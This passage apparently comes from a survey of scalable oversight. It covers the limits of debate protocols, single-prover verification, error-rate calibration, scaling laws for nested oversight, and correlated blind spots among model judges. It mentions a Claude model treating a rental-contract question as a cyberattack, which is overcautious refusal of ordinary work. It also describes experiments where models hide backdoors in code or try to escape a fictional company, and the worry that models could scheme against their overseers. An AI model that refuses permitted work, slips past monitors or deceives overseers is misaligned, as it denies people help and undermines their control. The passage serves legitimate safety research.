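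Bob wins only because he knows the true count in every range Alice mentions. For 300-digit numbers, no known method could give him those counts within the lifetime of the universe. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never gets the final step wrong, and that the debaters are at an equilibrium where neither could do better by arguing differently. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They argue that, at least in principle, a weak judge needn't limit how capable a model can become.

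### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited ability turned out to matter a great deal. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither side can find.

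Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with a 1,000-step argument. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he worked out the right answer another way, but he has to challenge a particular step. If he picks one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge inspects a correct step and Alice wins. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess correctly which half contains the flaw about ten times in a row. Training a model on these verdicts would almost always reward obfuscation.

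The judge can't fix this by changing the rules. If Bob has to point out the flaw, Alice wins with a false argument. If he only has to say that a flaw exists, he can defeat any long argument, including a true one. The two arguments look nearly the same to the judge, because every step of the true one is correct and so are 999 steps of the false one.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can choose some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could escape this particular trap by explaining that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves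 little.

The physics arguments worried the researchers more because these arguments resembled honest ones. A dishonest debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had accumulated enough false claims to make the wrong answer follow easily. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed at least 99% confidence about a single claim to favour the honest side.

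Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only verify arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if it has many flaws. If Alice's 1,000-step argument could fail only with 100 false steps, Bob would find one in every ten random tries, on average. Irving says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that amplification and constitutional AI could run into the same problem. Later theorems mostly avoid it by restricting the kinds of argument they cover.

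### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one way to avoid obfuscation. Alice must write out all of her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob is able to check each step himself, so he can go through all 1,000 and find the false one without guessing.

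If the full reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The theorem assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step.

This first version treats human judgement as a fixed yes or no, although people often disagree. A second theorem allows for this by giving each answer a probability. For example, suppose Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because she predicts 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob objects, so the judge asks a group of people about that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

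Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them:

$$\text{change in the conclusion's probability} < K \times \text{largest change in any answer's probability}$$

The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even then, a constant number of judgements can be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. That is surely more than necessary, but the judge has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point, and an ordinary poll would need hundreds of thousands of answers to do that. A model trained to imitate people could easily supply the answers, but the guarantee would then depend on how well it imitates them.

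Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this second theorem in Lean, with slightly different details, so the main doubt is about its assumptions. The most limiting one is that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps people can judge. For a large code change, she would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post from the same project, considers a model that has learned shortcuts people can't follow. If the model takes 10,000 steps and each needs another 10,000 to explain, the full argument has 100 million steps.

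Alice could write out only her own 10,000 steps and then explain the one Bob challenges, for a total of 20,000. But her steps are now large claims that Bob may be unable to check, so she can hide a false one among them and the obfuscation problem returns. The post suggests letting Bob test Alice on similar problems that he has built around a secret solution. For example, if she says she can tell whether large numbers have factors in a given range, he could multiply two primes and ask her about the product. This works only in some cases.

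### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice skip most of the details but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, so he no longer has to identify the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice scores more the further off Bob was, but only if she gets the direction right.

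In the 1,000-step example, Bob says that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, she will almost certainly pick a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. She therefore earns almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

Unfortunately, Bob can use the same answer against an honest Alice. If all 1,000 steps are true and he gives each of them 99.9%, he is again off by only 0.1 points on every step, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The theorem therefore promises success for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

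$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho \varepsilon$$

The 1,000-step argument does very badly on this measure. If one randomly chosen step is false, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always invalidated, so ρ is 1,000. Now suppose that 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. Eliminating that majority requires flaws in 150 of the 600. If those 150 are chosen at random, each of the 600 has a 25% chance of being flawed, so ρ is only 4.

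With d the number of rounds after the first, the main theorem sets two limits on Alice's average score:

$$\text{honest Alice} \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any Alice} \leq \frac{P(\text{Alice is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most 60% of what an honest Alice can guarantee herself, plus η. The first limit holds only if the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. The second requires neither condition, so dishonest arguments lose on average even when they are unstable.

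This errs on the side of safety, but it excludes true arguments that Alice can only present in an unstable form, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those proofs in Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Another limitation is the amount of computation Bob may need. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee that Bob needs only about as much computation as Alice depends on dividing each claim into very few parts.

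A second theorem covers equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. It guarantees that Alice is right more than 1 − 5ε of the time if stability and Alice's ability to answer every subclaim each hold with probability 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). With ε = 1%, ρ = 2 and d = 3, each condition has to hold for about 99.94% of questions to guarantee that over 95% of the answers are right. This average over many questions may be good enough for training, but it's much less reassuring for a single decision about releasing a dangerous model.

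The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it with a new definition, which appears in the July 2026 version. The debate safety case discussed earlier relies on this protocol.

### Can one untrusted model be enough?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They look for methods that work with a single untrusted model. For ordinary computations, such methods have existed since the early 1990s, when theorists showed that one prover can convince a fast verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But those methods need a precise mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a computation that uses human judgement or web searches.

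Theorists treat sources such as human judgment as oracles, black boxes that answer questions without showing how. The debate theorem of 2018 still holds when the computation uses an oracle, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one question for it. The classical results for a single prover no longer hold, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle. For example, if the result depends on each of a million human answers, a verifier with one prover has to check them all.

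They get around this by considering only robust computations, in which changing a small share of the oracle's answers doesn't change the result. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgements and would survive changes to any 50 of them. To prove a false conclusion, a model would have to misreport more than 50. The protocol requires the model to commit to a set of answers and prove that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers, and if it checks 60, it has a better than 95% chance of catching at least one false one. Another of their protocols drops the robustness condition but requires an oracle with a simple algebraic structure.

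A newer protocol relies on overseers' ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later, which they can't do with a person. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier asks the model about one part of its answer, resets it and asks about another part, so the model can't adjust false answers to fit earlier questions. The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because cryptography depends on unproven assumptions, which face increasing scrutiny from AI.

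One test used a simple image classifier in the role of the human judge. The verifier needed a median of about 76 answers from the classifier, while the largest computation used 67 million. Verification was faster than doing the computation directly only when the computation used more than about seven million answers. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't reach.

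Both single-prover approaches require a written procedure whose result counts as the right answer. This could work for checking hundreds of pages of company records against a list of laws, an example from Guan and colleagues. It's much harder for a question like "will this training method produce an honest model?", where nobody knows what procedure to write down. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes random mistakes, but not ones that most people share.

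### A limit on how often an agent does harm

A different kind of guarantee applies to an agent's actions during deployment. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has several weak overseers score each action the agent is considering. They also score a safe default, such as doing nothing. Each action receives a penalty for differing from the default in the overseers' scores, and the agent takes the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty. A number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and it changes after every action:

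$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harmful actions the developer will accept, η scales the adjustment, and ℓ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 5% and η = 1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 does harm, λ keeps rising until the agent falls back on the safe default.

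The proof shows that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof uses conformal decision theory, which doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

The method needs someone to see whether each action did harm. If overseers notice only half of the harmful actions, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for harm that shows up quickly, like a failed test or a deleted file, than for a security hole that nobody finds for a year. Limiting the average rate of harm also offers little protection if a single action could be catastrophic.

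### When the judge is wrong

The debate theorems define the right answer as the one that follows from what people would say, so they can't reveal a mistake in human judgement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate and on single provers shares this feature. In practice, people make mistakes, and a debater can learn which ones.

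Suppose people consistently misjudge 1% of the steps they might be shown. A correct argument of 1,000 steps then contains about ten that the judge would wrongly reject, and a dishonest Bob needs only one of them to win. Debate's efficiency makes this worse, because the verdict depends on a single step that a debater has chosen.

UK AISI's alignment team has proposed a weaker assumption, that people are wrong about some small share of questions but nobody knows which. The debate protocol would then search for a set of possible human errors, no larger than that share, that would reverse the verdict, and report that the answer is uncertain if it found one. Irving's May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses the problem. The proposal still needs a limit on how often people are wrong, which is hard to establish for questions whose answers nobody knows.

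Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees that hold even when the person checking makes mistakes. In their method, the person checks parts of a model's argument one at a time and accepts the claim after enough successful checks. Anyone using the method must supply limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person makes a mistake in a check.

More checks catch more false claims, but each one is also another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. In a 1,000-step argument with one false step, a reviewer has to check 950 random steps for a 95% chance of including the false one. If she wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000, a sound argument passes all 950 checks only 39% of the time. If false arguments always had at least 50 false steps, about 60 checks would be enough, and sound arguments would pass 94% of the time. So human error is another reason to prefer arguments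 that don't depend on every step.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium. Resolution, which Irving co-founded, says in its 2026 founding announcement that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have convergence guarantees, but not when they train neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove that oversight works under stated assumptions about training, and to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't aim to prove that neural network training converges.

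Prover-estimator debate shows how large this gap can be. The proof constructs a good Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure "cannot be run", because each correction requires the true answers, and finding those would take exponential computation. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to train him. Alice's score isn't a reliable sign that training has succeeded either, because the theorem limits what a dishonest Alice can earn only against a good Bob. If Bob is poorly trained, she may score well with wrong answers.

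Irving and colleagues worried about unstable training in 2018. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they never see any, and if one then tried lying, the other might lose. In his recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving describes two ways that training could go wrong as models become superhuman. Training might be able to settle into either a good or a bad outcome, depending on how well the model behaves at the start. Or the method might have no good outcome, in which case training harder makes things worse.

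Experiments can't yet show which is more likely. Irving says that current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours.

### Irving's statement that no proof exists

In the same interview, Irving describes a simple mathematical model of an AI system with "some basket of superintelligent heuristics", meaning very good intuitions or rules of thumb. He asks whether anyone could prove that scalable oversight would work even in this toy setting, and answers that "currently you absolutely cannot do that". He adds that no method in use definitely works at scale.

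This is consistent with the theorems, including the ones on debate that Irving co-wrote in 2018, 2023 and 2025. Each guarantee relies on an assumption that could fail for a model with superhuman intuitions.

| Result | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|
| Original debate theorem | The debaters can work out anything, so they can always find the flaw. |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The model can write out its whole argument in steps that people can judge. |
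| Prover-estimator debate | The model can answer every subclaim and find a stable way to divide the question. |
| Single-prover protocols | Somebody has written down a procedure that defines the right answer, and it is robust or uses a suitably simple oracle. |
| Calibrated conservatism | Somebody sees whether each action did harm. |

Irving's explanation of obfuscated arguments shows how debate could reach the wrong answer when models have intuitions they can't explain. A model may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than against it, even when the evidence against it should decide the matter. Suppose two copies of a model debate a research plan. Both have a strong and accurate sense that the plan will fail, but they can only explain the reasons in its favour. The judge approves the plan, and training rewards the copy that defended it.

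His statement is about what anyone can prove, so it doesn't show that oversight will fail. Developers may find that the important questions have stable arguments, or that models can explain most of what they have learned.

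## What happens as the gap between overseer and model widens?

Oversight tends to become less reliable as the gap between overseer and model widens. The rate of decline depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for models that are more capable than people in all areas. The usual answer to a large gap is nested oversight, a chain in which people check a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model, once approved, helps to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a single check succeeds and how often a whole chain does in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

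### Rating both sides

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles, and each received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

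$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 9% if the Guard is 400 points behind and rises to 91% if it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then asked how skill at each game depends on general ability. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected a curve made of three straight pieces. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all and its rating stays flat, like that of a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises steadily. Above g₂ it is flat again, because nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than perfectly. In symbols, the rating in the game is

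$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues tested for this shape with a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three pieces, levelling off once the models had found the perfect strategy. This shows that the shape can occur in a simple game with a known solution, but it is weak evidence about where the flat parts would lie in real supervision, or whether there would be any.

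### Four games and what winning them means

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters have argued for three rounds | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
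| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Houdinis improved much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis barely did | 9.4% |

The last column is calculated for a final model 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the number of steps that gives the best result.

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who flips a coin also scores 50%. Random players almost never win the other three games, so a 10% success rate there may reflect more skill than 51.7% does in debate. The flat line for debaters offers limited reassurance because the Houdini model plays both sides. One side defends the correct answer, so a more capable Houdini also argues better for the truth. A judge could do well in this game and still be fooled by a single, very persuasive liar.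 The main debate result also comes from only 20 questions, and on one of the three other question sets even the judges hardly improved.

In the code game, the overseer also gets credit when the Houdini fails to produce a working flaw. More capable Houdinis produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder to spot. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects the Houdini's programming skill, and it may flatten once models rarely fail at the programming. But the flaws were simple enough that people would often find them obvious, while real attacks can be spread across many files.

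The wargame is the hardest to interpret. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated five simulated months and then decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends on what Gemini judged plausible. Gemini also reused the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. Another limitation is that describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

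A bigger problem is that the lines have to extend well beyond the data. The weakest model in the study had an Arena rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, a range of 274 points, so any gap of 400 points lies partly outside the data. Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue straight, without the flat section that appeared in Nim. The true figures would be worse if Guards level off before Houdinis do, and better if Houdinis level off first. In a post about *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers say that the chance of success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, more than three times the range they measured.

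The Arena ratings have problems too. The AI newsletter *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025) reports an analysis showing that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score.

The calculation for chains also assumes that once a Guard beats a Houdini, the Houdini becomes trustworthy and can serve as the next Guard. The researchers told models to misbehave and counted how often other models stopped them, but nothing in the experiments made a model more trustworthy. Catching a model hiding a flaw in a program is a good reason not to make it the next overseer. In a real chain, developers would also have to use the overseer's findings to train a trustworthy successor, and the study did not test that step.

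Clark finds the study slightly reassuring. He concludes that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves by limiting how fast those systems act, for example by letting the guard take 100 actions for each one the genius takes. That may well be right, but it differs from the study's idea. A nested chain uses successive overseers, all of which have to succeed, whereas Clark's extra actions give one overseer more chances. In the wargame, both sides had five actions per turn.

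The study's method is more useful than its percentages because it lets researchers measure whether overseers or the models they oversee gain more from general ability. The results show that this varies from task to task.

### How many steps are best?

More steps make each handover easier, but they also add handovers that can fail. Engels and colleagues work this out for the simple case in which every point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Let b be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If n equal steps cover a total gap of Δ, each Guard faces a Houdini that is Δ/n points more capable. The chance that all n Guards win is

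$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - b)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 400 points, this gives the following results.

| Steps | No advantage (b = 0) | b = 400 | b = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

If the Guard has no advantage, splitting the gap makes oversight less likely to succeed, because even a Guard facing its equal wins only half the time. If it has a large advantage, two steps are best. Setting the derivative of P(n) to zero shows that, as the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for 1,500. For the four real games, whose slopes differ, the researchers tried every number of steps from 1 to 20. In the code game, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best elsewhere.

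Very small steps don't make failure negligible in this model. With b = 400, a Guard still loses 9% of its games to a Houdini of equal ability, so a long chain of tiny steps would eventually fail. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps, so the chain becomes safer only if each handover becomes less than half as likely to fail. People who argue for small steps often leave this condition out.

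### Five handovers at 90%

Suppose a chain has five handovers, each with a 90% chance of producing a sound overseer. If failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

For the whole five-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each handover would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compare nested oversight with nuclear power, where the US standard is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. For a five-step chain to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each handover would have to fail less than about once in 50,000. Developers may also have to repeat the whole process for new systems. If each round carried a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 rounds.

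Shared errors raise the 59% chance of success. If all five handovers succeed or fail for the same reason, such as a training method that works either at every step or at none, the whole chain has a 90% chance of success, because the last four add no new risk. But failures with a common cause are harder to repair, since the next overseer is unlikely to notice what the last one missed.

The 59% figure applies only if every failure is final. If an unsound overseer still has a 50% chance of being followed by a sound model, perhaps because people notice the problem in time, the chance that the fifth model is sound rises to about 84%. If an unsound overseer always approves an unsound successor, the chance is 59% again, and the later checks are also worthless as evidence, because a corrupted chain produces the same five approvals as a sound one.

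An early mistake can also make later overseers gradually less reliable. If each overseer inherits some of the last one's confusion, so that reliability falls from 90% to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, the chain succeeds only 32% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment* notes that amplification depends on errors not building up in this way.

### Do overseers share the blind spots of the models they judge?

An overseer can repair a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

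$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

On questions with two options, two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

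Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The preference for similar models weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

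Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Harder questions explained little of this. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of it, because two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake if the key is wrong. They acknowledge that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice tests.

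*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models of similar size, or from the same company, agreed more often on mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for size and company.

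Kim and colleagues also had one model judge the others, using its own answers as the key. This overrated weaker models, which got credit for mistakes they shared with the judge, and underrated stronger ones, which lost credit when they were right and the judge was wrong. An overseer that checks work by solving the problem itself has the same weakness, which gets worse as the gap widens. A judge that reads the stronger model's reasons might do better, but the researchers didn't test that in this comparison.

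These findings complicate nested oversight. A small gap between overseer and model helps the overseer follow the work, but models of similar ability from the same company are also the most likely to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues found larger gains from weak-to-strong training when the two models differed more. The best overseer might therefore be a model that is nearly as capable but makes different mistakes, and such models seem to be getting rarer.

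Adding more overseers helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

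Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the effective number of independent judges above about 2.6. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. But the correct answers came from majority votes among 100 people, who disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

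Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that averaging can't remove errors that all of them endorse. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to make the same mistakes. The data couldn't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human ratings.

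The most detailed measurement is from November 2026. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the rate at which each model accepts false claims reduces it to 4.2%.

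Gorbett and colleagues found something close to this in 15 models. They used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing an overseer from a different company is therefore a weak precaution compared with choosing a more accurate one. But developers will lack an accurate overseer once a model is well ahead of everything available to check it.

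The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. They asked each model about pairs of claims that contradict each other, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers both accepted were false, and this check could establish without an answer key that at least 11% were false. It misses any error that both models make consistently, so a well-trained overseer could pass it and still be wrong.

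### Is human ability a breaking point?

Irving expects some kind of phase shift when models pass human ability. He says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that current models behave reassuringly because they are trained on tasks where they are still below human level in many ways, so people can tell whether the training signal is right. Once models pass that level, people can no longer tell, and the models' behaviour could change suddenly.

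Irving traces his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to blackboard discussions at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei thought a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving trusts this kind of generalisation less, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

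His interviewer, Tom Reed, objects that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving agrees that generalisation may improve with capability but thinks developers rely on this too heavily. As a counterexample, he cites a recent Claude model that treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. Both anecdotes involve models moving to a new kind of task. They make a sudden change at human level more believable, but they aren't evidence that one will happen.

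The opposing view is that no single step has to be large. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far when computing power and research effort increase gradually, although progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If so, developers could test their methods at each stage and prepare for the next few. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes a similar argument by analogy. It would be hard to predict what would happen to a person whose thinking suddenly became 100 times faster, but many gradual increases might be safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the hope that each model can do the extra work needed to align a slightly better successor.

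These views conflict less than they seem to, because continuity is a claim about capabilities and Irving's worry is about supervision. A model's arguments could become a little longer and subtler every month until people can no longer follow them. Small steps between models keep each overseer close in capability to its successor, but people can still fall far behind both. Shah and colleagues themselves expect supervision to become harder as the gap between overseer and model widens.

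At that point, people lose their independent way of finding out that the chain has gone wrong. While models are below expert level, an expert can inspect any link and correct it. Later, people have to rely on the judgments of the models in the chain and on the consequences they can observe. Irving describes the problem as one of order. He thinks all would go well if a perfectly behaved superintelligent model could supervise the training of its predecessors, but developers have to begin with the weaker models.

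People probably won't lose the ability to oversee models in every field at once. Proof checkers already let people rely on mathematics they can't follow, but in research planning, people might become unable to judge a model's work while the model is still worse than people at other things. So "human level" is probably a series of thresholds, and crossing some of them may cause little trouble.

Some evidence suggests that small steps help. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles when they used models of intermediate size. Critics may also improve along with the models they check. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to critique, but were also better at critiquing. In both experiments, researchers could check the results against answers or judgements they trusted, and no model was trying to deceive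 its overseer.

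## Can it be trusted to judge alignment research and safety evidence?

There is little evidence so far that it can. AI agents do alignment research well when a benchmark scores their results, but they are poor judges of research that has no score. Existing oversight methods also have no good way to combine many pieces of safety evidence into one estimate.

Oversight matters most when it is used to judge alignment research and safety evidence, because mistakes there can affect later models. A reviewer who misjudges a code change leaves her company with one bad change, but if she misjudges research meant to make the next model safe, the company may release a dangerous model and then use it for safety work on the model after that. Human alignment researchers are slow and scarce compared with AI systems, so developers have strong reasons to automate their work, but someone then has to judge whether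 the automated research is good.

### How honest research could mislead

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, May 2026) argues that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no model tries to sabotage it. The paper describes a chain of AI agents in which each generation works with people on the safety of the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

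Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could produce research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake, so that the developers fail but believe they have succeeded. They set aside two obvious ways the plan could fail, which are that the first agent might already be scheming or that the researchers might find no way to make the next agent safe.

Their argument starts from a difference in what researchers can measure. People who try to make models more capable can usually measure what they want by training a model and running a benchmark. Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Deciding what the results imply about the model they care about is one of the hard-to-supervise tasks described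 earlier, and so is deciding how much a hundred such results prove together.

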